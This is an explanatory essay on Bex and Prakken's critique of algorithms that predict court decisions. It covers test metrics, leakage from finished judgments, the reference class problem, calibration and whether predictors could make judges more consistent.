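# Bex and Prakken's critique of algorithms that predict court decisions

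## What court-decision predictors do, and whether they predict

Researchers in legal judgment prediction train algorithms to output the decision in a court case from a description of the case. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, and the field grew quickly once courts began putting large numbers of judgments online. In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) argued that such an algorithm can help a judge with an individual case only if it gives legal justifications for its predictions, that is, reasons that bear on the legal merits of the case. They argued that the judge should consider only those justifications and ignore the prediction itself, however well the algorithm scored on past cases.

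Floris Bex and Henry Prakken are Dutch researchers in artificial intelligence and law. In 2020 Bex held a chair in data science and the judiciary at Tilburg University and was scientific director of the Dutch police's AI laboratory, while Prakken was professor of legal informatics and legal argumentation at Groningen. Both also taught AI at Utrecht University. They first made their case to Dutch lawyers in the journal Ars Aequi, in an article whose English title is *The legal prediction industry* (2020). The paper quoted above followed in June 2021 at ICAIL, the main international conference on AI and law, and holds the philosophical core of the argument. In December 2021 they took up a further question at the JURIX conference, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* Prakken restated the whole critique in a JURIX talk in Brno in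 December 2024, *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*

Bex and Prakken's critique covers only decision predictors, which output the final decision that a judge would otherwise take, such as violation or no violation, or guilty or not guilty. It excludes algorithms that estimate the length of a sentence or the amount of damages. It also excludes what they call algorithmic experts, which estimate a fact relevant to the decision, such as the risk of reoffending. They object to judges using decision predictors, but not in principle to litigants or legal scholars doing so. A company that sues often can gain from slightly better odds, whatever those odds are based on.

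### Training, testing and scoring

Researchers build a decision predictor from cases that courts have already decided. They give the algorithm a training set of case descriptions with their outcomes, and it fits a statistical relation between features of the descriptions and the outcomes. They then run it on a test set of decided cases withheld from training and compare its outputs with the courts' decisions. When cases are scarce, they often use cross-validation, in which they split the collection into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served once as the test set.

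Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. It hides which mistakes the algorithm makes, so researchers also report precision (the share of predictions of one outcome that are right) and recall (the share of that outcome's cases that the algorithm finds). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 2019 Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling, then at the University of Groningen, tested a predictor on 916 cases about the right to a fair trial from the European Court of Human Rights (the Court). The Court had found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) in half of them, 458 cases. The predictor labelled 407 cases as violations and was right about 346, so its precision was 85% and its recall 76%. F1 for "violation" comes to 0.80. Accuracy over both outcomes was 81%.

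Many papers report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each outcome, which gives a rare outcome the same weight as a common one. An algorithm that always outputs the common answer can have high accuracy, but its F1 for the other outcome is zero, which lowers its macro-F1.

### Metadata, text and legal factors

Bex and Prakken classify decision predictors by their input. Some use case metadata that have nothing to do with the merits. Their example is Daniel Katz and colleagues (2017), who predicted US Supreme Court decisions from data such as the kind of case, its date and the lower court it came from, and got 70% right. In the Dutch article, Bex and Prakken parody the best explanation such an algorithm could offer, one that nobody could put in a judgment: the court will affirm because that is what it usually does in economic cases under this chief justice.

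A text-based predictor instead learns correlations between the wording of case documents and outcomes. The studies of the Court described below use such predictors, and Bex and Prakken put the scores at 75 to 80%. The input looks legal because it consists of the facts and the procedural history, but the correlations need not be legal ones. In one of these studies, the three word sequences that pointed most strongly to a violation were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant".

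A factor-based predictor takes a list of legally relevant features as input. Kevin Ashley and colleagues built such systems for American disputes about the misuse of trade secrets. People read each case and mark factors such as whether the information gave a competitive advantage, whether someone signed a non-disclosure agreement, and whether a competitor could have reverse-engineered the product. The algorithm relates these factors to the outcomes of earlier cases, and it can point to a precedent that shares them. Bex and Prakken cite accuracies of up to 88% and 92% for systems of this family, well above the other two families. But people must mark the factors by hand, which Bex and Prakken concede is itself a form of legal interpretation, so part of the judge's work is done before the algorithm runs.

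### Two studies of the European Court of Human Rights

The study that made the field famous outside computer science appeared in October 2016, and a British newspaper announced an artificially intelligent "judge". In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) collected 584 cases in English: 250 under Article 3 of the Convention (torture and inhuman treatment), 80 under Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 under Article 8 (private and family life). For each article, they kept every case with the less common outcome and randomly selected the same number with the more common outcome, so exactly half the cases were violations.

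They removed the passage in which the Court announces its ruling. In the remaining text, they counted the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words and grouped those that tend to appear in the same cases into 30 "topics" per article. They classified the cases with a support vector machine, a standard algorithm that here gives each feature a weight for or against "violation". With tenfold cross-validation, average accuracy was 76% using the section on the circumstances of the case, 75% using the full text, 78% using the topics, and 79% using topics and circumstances together. Accuracy was lowest, at 62%, using the section with the legal arguments, but 360 of the 584 cases had no such section, so little can be concluded from that figure.

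Prakken told his 2024 audience that this system needs most of the decision it is supposed to predict. That slightly overstates the problem, because the circumstances section alone did as well as the full text. But the Court also wrote that section and published it with the ruling. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that they used judgments as a stand-in for the applications and briefs that parties file, which they could not access. They said the method should work on those documents if they are similar enough to judgments.

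Bex and Prakken hold that the correlations in such a system reveal nothing about the legal reasons for an outcome. The evidence is more mixed than they allow. One topic that counted against a violation of Article 3 concerned long prison sentences, which the Court seldom treats as inhuman in themselves. Another, about failures to enforce domestic judgments, counted towards a violation of Article 6, which also matches the case law. But a topic about killings counted against a violation of Article 3 only because the Court concentrated on the right to life in those cases and rarely went on to consider Article 3 separately. The weights therefore reflect both legal doctrine and the Court's routine, and the output does not distinguish between them.

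Aletras and colleagues suggested that lawyers and judges could use such a system to find cases quickly and to extract patterns associated with certain outcomes. They also suggested that the Court could use it to prioritise applications with a likely violation, but they did not propose that it decide cases.

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling extended the work to nine articles of the Convention and many more cases. They left out the Court's legal reasoning because it sometimes reveals the verdict, and average accuracy was still 75%. They also tested a deliberately crude predictor that used only the judges' surnames, and its accuracy was 65%.

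Their most sobering result came from training only on earlier cases and testing on later ones, which they did for Articles 3, 6 and 8. The main experiment had mixed old and new cases at random between training and testing. With the cases separated by date, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, depending on how recent the training cases were. The smaller training set does not explain the whole fall, because accuracy barely changed when they trained on a random mix of years cut to the same size. The set's size probably contributed only at the longest gap, about ten years, where the set was smallest.

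In the Dutch article, Bex and Prakken made light of the 75% with a comparison. The Court finds a violation in 76% of its cases on average, so anyone who always answers "violation" beats the trained algorithm. This mixes two different collections. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling had discarded surplus cases until both outcomes were equally common, and on that collection "always violation" scores 50%. The right baseline is therefore 50%, for their result and for the 79% of Aletras and colleagues. (They also ran the predictor on the surplus cases, which for eight of the nine articles were all violations. There the lazy answer would score 100%.)

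The remark has more force if the predictor is applied to the Court's actual caseload. Suppose it recognises 75% of violations and 75% of non-violations, and take 100 cases of which 76 are violations. It gets 57 of the violations and 18 of the 24 non-violations right, 75 in all, one fewer than always answering "violation" would. But its outputs carry information. When it outputs "violation" it is right 57 times out of 63, or 90%, and when it outputs "no violation" it is right 18 times out of 37, about twice the base rate of 24%. Bex and Prakken grant in a footnote that the algorithm sometimes recognises a case without a violation, which always answering "violation" can never do.

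### Facts written after the decision

A more serious doubt is whether most of these systems predict anything. The problem is leakage, which occurs when the input contains information that reveals the outcome and that nobody would have had before the decision. Even a judgment's section on the facts can reveal the outcome, because the court writes it when it knows how the case ends. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why this section differs from what the parties knew beforehand. Each side revises its account in reply to the other, and witnesses change their stories at the hearing. The court settles disputes of fact and then keeps only the facts that matter under the rules it has chosen to apply.

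Aletras and colleagues had anticipated this and thought the danger was limited at the Court because it mostly accepts the facts as national courts found them and has to present them neutrally. They added that in most cases the parties dispute the legal meaning of the facts, not the facts themselves. These points are reasonable, but only an experiment could show how much they reduce the danger.

The Court makes one possible because it often publishes a "communicated case" when it asks a government to respond to an application. This document summarizes the applicant's account and lists questions for the government, and it frequently appears years before the judgment. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues used cases that had both a communicated case and a final judgment. They trained and tested the same algorithms once on the facts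 in the judgment and once on the communicated case, always testing on a later year than they trained on. Their hierarchical version of BERT, a neural network for text, had these macro-F1 scores:

| Year of the test cases | Facts from the final judgment | Communicated case |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

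Medvedeva and McBride quote the scores for 2019, 0.92 on final judgments and 0.64 on communicated cases, which show the largest gap. In the three years before, the gap was 0.16 to 0.18. In 2020 it reversed because the score on final judgments fell sharply, for reasons that Medvedeva and colleagues looked for and could not find. A drop of about 0.17 is therefore a safer figure. Not all of this drop comes from leakage, since a communicated case gives only the applicant's side and the algorithm loses legitimate information too. Cutting the judgments' facts down to the length of the communicated cases did not hurt a simpler algorithm, so length does not explain the drop.

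The lazy answer deserves another look here, because these test sets were not balanced. In 2019, 58% of the test cases were violations, and the algorithms working from communicated cases had accuracies of 61 to 67%. In 2020 violations made up 67%, and the best of the three algorithms reached 65%. On real forecasts, then, Bex and Prakken's jibe about always answering "violation" comes true for at least one year, if one counts only right answers. (By macro-F1 the algorithms still win easily.)

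Medvedeva and colleagues proposed calling the task "forecasting" when the input predates the decision and "classifying" when it does not. By this standard, even the test on later years described above was classification, because its input came from finished judgments. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022) used similar distinctions to review earlier studies in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*.

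Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claim to predict court decisions, and found that only 12, about 7%, used suitable data. Three more might have, but their data are private and their descriptions are too unclear to tell. The suitable studies report scores between 56% and 79%. They include the study by Katz and colleagues, which scored 70%, so the predictor with the least legal content is one of the few that predict decisions. Only one study that trained on text scored above 70%. It reached 75% on communicated cases, but a follow-up on similar data scored between 65% and 68%. Papers that use finished judgments report scores of up to 98% for the Court and 99% for French courts.

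In his talk, Prakken gave the survey's result as "159 of 171 papers (93%)" that need the decision they are meant to predict. That figure is 171 minus 12, so it counts the three unclear papers as needing the decision. The survey supports 156, or 91%. The difference is small, but "need" is also too strong for systems that nobody has yet tried on other input. Prakken's main objection is the reference class problem, which does not depend on leakage. He raised it when he asked what a judge can learn from the remaining 7%, since one case belongs to many classes with different frequencies.

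The survey also raises a problem for the kind of system Bex and Prakken prefer. Medvedeva and McBride discuss a predictor for fair-trial cases whose user must first answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority, and they conclude that the input already contains part of the decision. The same worry applies to trade-secret factors whenever the parties dispute them. Accuracies of 88% or 92% on cases that people coded from finished decisions are not comparable with 70% on information available before the decision.

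The best evidence that leakage may not be fatal comes from employment law. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 individual claims from UK employment tribunals, each labelled win, loss or other. The input was a few words describing the claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 words or word fragments long, which a large language model had written from the judgment. Their best simple algorithm, which counts three-word phrases, reached a macro-F1 of 62.27 out of 100. Two law doctoral students given the same input scored about 51.

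Watson and colleagues then had a language model go through the algorithm's 5,000 phrases and mark those that give the outcome away, such as "claimant failed to". It marked 200. An algorithm that saw only those 200 phrases still scored 56.07, whereas always answering "loss" would score about 22 on the overall mix of outcomes. But when they removed the 200 phrases and retrained the algorithm from scratch, its score fell only from 62.27 to 61.62. The algorithm uses the giveaway phrases when they are available but scores nearly as well using the others.

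It is unclear whether the signal from "elsewhere" existed before the hearing. The list of phrases is rough. Two legal reviewers who checked a sample of 30 agreed with each other on 73% of them, and the language model agreed with the more senior reviewer on only 53%. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a common wage claim that any claimant would know from the first day. The score of 56.07 may therefore overstate what leakage alone can do. The score of 61.62 may also overstate what remains without leakage, because every input was still a summary of a finished judgment. Deleting telltale phrases does not restore facts that the tribunal left out because they no longer mattered to the result. Claim forms and employers' responses would allow a proper test, but they remain largely closed to researchers.

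## Why test accuracy does not tell a judge how colleagues would decide

In 2018 a Dutch judge remarked that judges would soon have to explain why they deviate from an algorithm's prediction, and that those who deviate too often would have a problem. Prakken quoted the remark in his 2024 talk and asked whether it makes sense. It makes sense only if a good algorithm predicts the "normal" decision in the case, meaning the one a randomly chosen competent judge would probably take. A judge who wanted to decide otherwise would then have to point to something special about the case.

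Bex and Prakken found a similar idea in a management article by Boris Babic and colleagues, who wrote that one can train an AI system to forecast a user's decision "in a situation absent lapses in rationality". They took this to mean that an algorithm with a good test score predicts what any rational judge would decide. That reading stretches the original, because in a shortened version of the article, BusinessDay's *A better way to onboard AI*, the system compares a user's choice with that user's past choices and flags discrepancies. Decision predictors learn from many judges, so the question for a court is what a judge's colleagues would do.

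Judges have always had reasons to ask how their colleagues would decide a case. Knowing this helps them decide consistently, and if the great majority would decide a case one way, that is presumably the right way. Bex and Prakken accept this presumption, though they call it defeasible at best. They dispute that the algorithm shows the judge what colleagues would decide.

### The decision probability

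The judge needs to know the probability that an arbitrary competent and rational judge assigned to this particular case would make decision X, given that the algorithm predicts X. Bex and Prakken call this the decision probability and write it as Pr(X | "X"), where "X" in quotation marks is the algorithm's prediction of X.

Precision seems the natural measure of how likely a court is to find a violation when the algorithm predicts one. For the fair-trial predictor of Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, this probability, Pr(violation | "violation"), was 85% on the test set. Bex and Prakken do not insist on precision, because the problem they raise affects any figure from a test set. Such a figure describes cases that courts have already decided. To apply it to a new case, a judge must first infer that it holds for future cases in general and then that it holds for this case.

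### From the test set to future cases

To expect the same accuracy on future cases, one must assume that judges will continue to decide on the same grounds, that the mix of cases will stay the same, and that the algorithm made its test predictions for the right reasons.

The grounds can shift when opinions in society change or new judges arrive. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling found that accuracy fell when they separated training and test cases by date, which suggests that such shifts matter. A later experiment suggests that they have mattered less in recent years. In *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning Prediction Research*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) trained four kinds of algorithm on the Court's fair-trial cases. For each test year they trained once on earlier cases only and once on the same number of cases drawn at random from before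 and after that year. They scored the results with Matthews correlation, on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Over the test years 1979 to 2022, BERT scored 22 when trained on random cases and only 8 when trained on past ones. From 2000 onwards the two scores were 26.7 and 26.3, and those of a support vector machine were 35.3 and 35.0. It also made little difference whether the training cases went back 5 years or 35.

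The grounds for deciding fair-trial cases may have been fairly stable. But the algorithm's input came from finished judgments, so a stable way of writing them could produce the same result.

Researchers often break the assumption about the mix of cases by balancing their test sets. The imagined predictor that correctly classifies 75% of the cases with each outcome has a precision for "violation" of 90% on the Court's actual mix of cases but only 75% on a balanced test set. In the database that Steging and colleagues used, the share of violations ranged from 47% under Article 14 (discrimination) to 92% under Article 13 (the right to an effective remedy), so precision measured under one article is a poor guide to precision under another.

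An algorithm's test accuracy can carry over to new cases even if its predictions don't rest on good legal reasons, as long as the correlations it relies on last. For example, an algorithm that uses only the judges' surnames could stay as accurate while the same judges sit. Good legal reasons still matter because they give some grounds for expecting the correlations to last. In the Dutch article, Bex and Prakken describe a training set with many cases against a state that was going through an uprising or civil war. An algorithm could learn from it that cases against that state usually succeed, and keep predicting this after the conflict ends.

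A court could check much of this by scoring the algorithm on new cases as judges decide them. In his talk, Prakken was willing to grant all of it. He supposed that 85% of the test predictions were correct, that the cases were representative, correctly decided and not outdated, and that the algorithm was not overfitted (tuned to accidents of its training data). Even then, he said, a prediction that the plaintiff will win does not mean that the probability of the plaintiff winning is 85%.

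### From many cases to one

A test score is a frequency-type probability, which is the share of a class of events that turn out a certain way. The judge needs a belief-type probability, which is the degree to which a statement is believable and can concern a single event. The judge can set the belief equal to the frequency only by assuming that nothing else they know about the event is relevant.

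Prakken illustrated this with an example. Suppose that 98% of Italians eat pasta at least once a week, and that Claudia is Italian. If we know nothing else about her, 98% is a sensible probability that she does too. But Claudia has a pasta allergy, so the probability is zero, even though the 98% is still true of Italians as a group. A judge always has this kind of extra information, because the judge has the case file, while the test score concerns only the class of cases for which the algorithm made a certain prediction.

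Claudia's case is easy because the extra fact settles the matter, but the reference class problem is harder when no single class is clearly the right one. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the example of an insurer who wants the probability that Alice will die within a year. Women of her age with her blood pressure have one death rate. Adding her weight, job or marital status gives different rates, and a class of people who resemble her in every way would be too small to measure. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that this is really a problem, but it separates two versions. The metaphysical version is a problem for theories on which each event has a single true probability, while the epistemic version concerns which class a forecaster should choose. Bex and Prakken need only the epistemic version.

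Bex and Prakken also ask the reader to imagine that many cases are clear and the algorithm always gets them right, while many others are hard and it often gets them wrong. Suppose 60 out of 100 cases are clear and 40 are hard, and the algorithm correctly predicts all the clear ones and half of the hard ones. It is then right in 60 + 20 = 80 cases, so its accuracy is 80%. But its accuracy is 100% in the clear cases and only 50% in the hard ones, which for a yes-or-no question is no better than tossing a coin. The 80% figure is most misleading in the hard cases, where a judge is most likely to want help.

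A similar pattern appears in real data from the Court. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected the published votes in about 11,000 cases and found that the judges disagreed on only about 7% of the alleged violations. A version of BERT trained on legal text had an average F1 of 69 where the judges were unanimous and 54 where they were split. Its overall score was 68 because split votes were too rare to affect it much.

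According to Bex and Prakken, a judge can find out whether a case is clear or hard only by thinking about its particulars, and may then as well ignore the prediction. That is true in the example, where predictions in hard cases are worthless. But a judge can recognise that a case is hard and still be undecided, and might then have some use for predictions if they were right in 65% of hard cases.

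### Objections and replies

Bex and Prakken argue that a judge without a suitable frequency should form a probability from what is known about the case. They consider several defences of relying on the test score. One is that there are often no statistics on a narrower class of cases, so it is rational to use the broad one. They reply that this treats everything else the judge knows as irrelevant, which nobody has justified.

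Bex and Prakken argue that a counted frequency is not always better founded than a judge's hunch. Their example is an urn that holds 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. Someone who knows only this should give a ball from the top an 80% chance of being red. Then the person who filled the urn says that the red balls went in first and the blue ones after them, and that nobody shook or stirred it. Bex and Prakken suggest that a 20% chance of red now seems more rational. The chance is zero, because the top ball must be blue if the blue balls went in last and nothing moved. Their point still holds, since 80% is even further from zero than from 20%.

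A more practical proposal is to measure the algorithm's performance separately on different types of case. Bex and Prakken call this a good idea in theory. But someone must decide which types matter, and that amounts to building a model of the legally relevant reasons. The types may also contain too few cases to measure accuracy precisely. Steging and colleagues had 340 cases on freedom of assembly, and only 104 after balancing. If the algorithm gets 16 of 20 test cases of one type right, its measured accuracy is 80%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in law, proposes choosing the reference class, here the type of case, with statistical methods for model selection. That would make the choice less arbitrary but would not increase the number of cases.

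The last proposal is to use the algorithm's own probability for the case, Pr(X | F), where F is the set of features that represents the case. Many algorithms output this probability or allow it to be estimated. Bex and Prakken reply that it need not be related to how often the algorithm is right, since an algorithm can assign a high probability to a wrong prediction.

This reply is too hasty, because researchers can measure how well an algorithm's confidence matches its accuracy and can often correct the mismatch. Forecasts are calibrated if, among the cases to which the algorithm assigns an 80% probability, about 80% turn out as predicted. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the algorithm's confidence was off by 24 percentage points on average. They then divided its raw outputs by one constant, chosen on separate cases, which cut the error to 3 points and left the F1 score unchanged.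 The error for split votes was still 8 points, so even the corrected probabilities were less reliable in the hard cases.

It also did not measure how divided the judges were. Xu and colleagues compared the algorithm's probabilities with the share of judges who voted for a violation. The average gap was 26 points before the repair and 37 after it. The reason is probably that most votes are unanimous. If all seven judges vote for a violation, the share is 100%, and an algorithm that gives 70% misses it by 30 points, even if it is right in 70% of such cases. A calibrated probability expresses how uncertain the outcome is given the algorithm's input. A judge who asks what colleagues would decide may instead want to know whether they would disagree. (The votes are only a rough guide to that too, because the judges deliberate together first.)

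Large language models can state how confident they are, but their stated confidence also needs checking. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to choose the right legal holding (what an earlier case decided) or abstain. When none of the options was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, and its confidence in those wrong choices averaged 91%.

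### What a prediction can add to the file

These replies establish that a judge should not substitute the test score for what the case file shows. Bex and Prakken's further conclusion, that the judge should ignore the prediction, does not follow. Claudia's allergy and the order of the balls settle the question in those examples, so no further evidence could change the answer. But a case file often leaves a judge unsure what colleagues would do, and the prediction could then be useful evidence.

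Bayes' rule shows how a prediction could help. Suppose that a judge has read the file and thinks there is a 40% chance that a colleague would decide X. The judge also knows how the algorithm behaves in cases of this kind: it outputs X in 70% of the cases that colleagues decide X and in 30% of the others. If it now outputs X, the probability becomes

(0.40 × 0.70) / (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61.

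The judge should raise their estimate from 40% to about 61%. If the algorithm had predicted the opposite outcome, the judge should have lowered it to 22%. Neither update discards any of the judge's knowledge, because the 40% already includes it.

"In cases of this kind" refers to cases that look to the judge as this one does. Suppose the judge leans against X because of one passage in the file, and the algorithm's output depends on the same passage. The output then repeats what the judge has already taken into account. In the extreme case, the algorithm outputs X equally often whether or not colleagues would decide X, and the judge's estimate should stay at 40%.

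A test score does not give the rates at which a system outputs "violation" in violations and in non-violations. One system that Steging and colleagues built combined nine algorithms, one for each of nine articles of the Convention, and output "violation" if any of them did. Over 20,500 predictions its accuracy was 89%, and when it output "violation" it was right 94% of the time. But 91% of the test cases were violations. The system output "violation" in 94% of the violations and also in 65% of the non-violations, so this output is weak evidence of a violation. A judge who initially saw a 40% chance that colleagues would find a violation would raise it only to 49% by applying Bayes' rule with these rates, but to 94% by treating the system's precision as the probability. The rarer output "no violation" is more informative and would lower the same judge's estimate from 40% to 10%. Even the 49%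 is only an illustration, because the rates are averages over all the cases, including many in which a judge would never have started at 40%.

To get the right rates, a court would need a large number of cases in which the judge wrote down an estimate before seeing the algorithm's output, the algorithm used only documents available at that time, and other judges independently reached decisions on the same file. An ordinary test set has only the algorithm's output and one court's decision for each case.

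Filling in the missing numbers with estimates can make calibration worse. Surya Saka, of the company JudicialMind, had two large language models estimate how strongly individual facts supported an outcome, then combined the estimates using Bayesian updating and a related method. Saka (2026) reports in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* that the average calibration error rose from about 16 to 46 percentage points because the prior probabilities did not match.

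A theoretical result also supports part of Bex and Prakken's worry. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) studied people who see an algorithm's confidence and also have information that it lacks. They assumed that a rational person will not trust a prediction less when the algorithm's confidence or their own goes up. They proved that in some situations every such person decides less well than possible, even with a perfectly calibrated algorithm. This happens because calibration holds on average over all cases but can fail among the cases in which the person is, say, 40% sure.

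Their remedy is to calibrate the algorithm separately at each level of the person's own confidence, which requires the same record of earlier estimates as the Bayesian calculation. Data from four tasks with human decision makers suggested that confidence values adjusted in this way may improve decisions.

Bex and Prakken also assume that what the judge knows beyond the algorithm's input helps to predict how colleagues would decide. This is plausible, and it can be tested. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) group cases that no algorithm in a given family can tell apart, then check whether an expert can. In an X-ray task, human judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. A court could run the same test, and also check whether the algorithm can tell apart cases that look the same to the judge.

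### Calibration in many classes at once

Computer scientists have a partial answer to the problem of competing classes. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. For the Court, these could be cases about prisons, cases against a particular state, cases with several applicants, and combinations of these. The method finds a group in which the forecasts are too high or too low on average, corrects them there, and repeats. Each correction reduces the overall squared error, so the process eventually stops.

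Such a forecast agrees with both the frequency for prison cases and the frequency for cases against that state, so nobody has to decide in advance which matters more. This is a better reply than measuring performance on a few types of case. But it covers only groups that are large enough and can be identified from the algorithm's data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define the probability they estimate as conditional on the information available to the algorithm, which excludes whatever the judge learned at the hearing. They also explain that no method could guarantee accuracy for every possible subgroup from a small sample, since that would essentially require perfect predictions.

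Multicalibrated algorithms can still give different probabilities for the same case. Roth and colleagues showed how to reduce this disagreement. If two algorithms differ substantially on many cases, their method divides those cases into two groups, according to which algorithm gives the higher probability, and takes the larger group. The algorithms predict different average outcomes for that group, so the actual outcomes show that at least one of them is wrong. The method corrects an algorithm that is wrong and then repeats the comparison. After a limited number of rounds, the two algorithms are more accurate than before and agree on almost all cases.

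Agreement on a probability does not make it true of the individual case. Roth and colleagues give the example of a place where it rains on half of all days. Perhaps every day has a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps someone fixed in advance which days would be wet. Weather records would look the same in both situations. Similarly, judges might split evenly on each of the 40 hard cases, or they might be unanimous in every one, deciding half for X and half against. A court normally decides a case once, so an ordinary test set cannot show which is true. To find out, several judges would have to decide the same file independently.

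Roth and colleagues also consider a man named Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people about whom the two algorithms still disagree. The algorithms' agreement about everyone else does not help him. Roth and colleagues answer that such people are few, so an institution can give them more time and human expertise, for instance by sending their cases to a panel. A court could likewise treat disagreement between algorithms as a sign that a case may be hard. But agreement would not show that a case is clear, because both algorithms may lack the fact that makes it hard.

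## Whether predictors could make courts more consistent or reduce errors

Even if a prediction tells a judge little about a single case, a court might want all its judges to use the algorithm, in the hope of more consistent decisions or fewer wrong ones. People who expect this often argue that if an algorithm recognises skin cancer better than oncologists do, an oncologist ought to consult it, and that judges should likewise consult an algorithm that predicts decisions.

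### Predicting and deciding

In the Dutch article, Bex and Prakken reply that the medical algorithm and the doctor do the same task. Both judge from a picture whether a birthmark is cancerous, and someone can check both answers by examining the cells under a microscope. The medical counterpart of a decision predictor would be an algorithm that forecasts from the picture what the doctor will say. If it correctly forecast that the doctor would miss a tumour, that would count as a success. Likewise, a decision predictor succeeds whenever it correctly predicts a legally wrong decision. Its accuracy cannot show that it decides better than judges, because that accuracy is measured against the judges' own decisions.

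Test accuracy can also understate how good an algorithm is. Suppose every case has one right answer, judges find it 70% of the time, the algorithm finds it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They then agree in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases. Since test accuracy measures agreement with the judges, the algorithm scores only 66%, even though it is right more often than they are.

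Bex and Prakken add that judges look for legally relevant relations, not statistical ones. A judge may think it relevant that a defendant would lose a job by going to prison. Employment correlates with neighbourhood, so an algorithm may learn to rely on the address. But no judge could justify imprisoning one defendant and sparing his accomplice because the first lives in the Bronx and the second on the Upper East Side.

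Bex and Prakken have no fundamental objection to algorithmic experts, such as those that estimate the risk of reoffending or the nitrogen emissions from a planned activity. The performance of these algorithms can be compared with that of human experts, because a released prisoner, for example, either reoffends or does not. Judges are not experts in such fields, so Bex and Prakken see less point in having judges examine the grounds for each estimate. They think technical experts should establish whether an algorithm is good enough in general, and that courts need rules on admitting its evidence, as they have for human experts.

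The contrast is less clear in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk assessment in criminal courts. Most validation studies count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, although many crimes go unreported, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The reference class problem arises here too, since the judge has information about the defendant that the tool lacks. Bex and Prakken accept algorithmic experts for the practical reason that the judge lacks the expertise to do better, but this will not be true of every judge or every tool.

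### Three senses of predictability

In their JURIX paper, Bex and Prakken identify three things people could mean when they promise that algorithms will improve "predictability" and "consistency": different judges would decide the same case alike, courts would decide similar cases alike, or someone betting on many cases would win more often.

If a court required all its judges to follow the same algorithm, they would decide the same case alike. The algorithm's accuracy would also rise to 100%, because accuracy measures how often its predictions match the judges' decisions. This would be true of any algorithm, even one that predicted a win for the plaintiff whenever the case number was even. Some of the decisions in the training data may have been wrong, and Bex and Prakken fear that the predicted decision would come to count as the legally correct one even if nobody could justify it.

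Bex and Prakken conclude that nobody can know whether judges would become more consistent if they could consult the algorithm instead of having to obey it. They argue that a judge still could not tell whether colleagues would take the predicted decision. They also warn that judges might feel pressure to accept that decision, think less hard about the case and become intellectually "lazy".

A rough calculation suggests that this is too pessimistic about consistency, if consistency only means agreement. Suppose that two judges would each decide X with a probability of 80%, independently of each other. They agree 68% of the time. If a prediction of X raises both probabilities to 90%, they agree 82% of the time, and if the opposite prediction lowers both to 60%, they agree 52% of the time. On these numbers, a predictor makes judges agree more often on average if it matches the majority view in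 more than about 53% of cases, which even a mediocre predictor could do. But it would draw judges towards the majority view whether or not that view was right. Prakken's claim in his 2024 talk that data-driven predictors can at best promote consistency in undesirable ways fits this calculation.

Deciding similar cases alike is harder, because someone has to say which cases are similar. A prediction for one case gives no information about others. A text-based predictor may miss a small difference in wording that matters greatly in law, or treat two cases differently because of a difference that is legally irrelevant. It would apply its own standard of similarity consistently, but that standard may differ from the law's.

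Predictability in the gambler's sense does not depend on courts treating like cases alike. Outcomes may be hard to foresee even in a perfectly consistent court if most cases differ substantially. Bex and Prakken accept that a gambler who knows little beyond the algorithm's prediction and its track record does well to use them.

### How consistent judges are without help

Bex and Prakken also point out that one cannot simply assume that judges are less consistent without an algorithm than with one. That is fair, but there is now a good deal of evidence that unaided judges differ. The most persuasive evidence comes from courts that assign cases at random, since each judge then gets a similar mix of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation between judges under random assignment.

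In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues examined 22,361 bail decisions from Harris County, Texas, where magistrates chose between releasing a defendant on a personal bond and requiring cash bail. When they matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

Neither figure describes the whole court. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases, so two random decisions would agree about 71% of the time. The matched cases are therefore probably unrepresentative of the court's cases. Manchanda and colleagues had also removed about 18% of the decisions beforehand because no good simple model of the magistrate could reproduce them. This may make individual magistrates look more self-consistent than they are.

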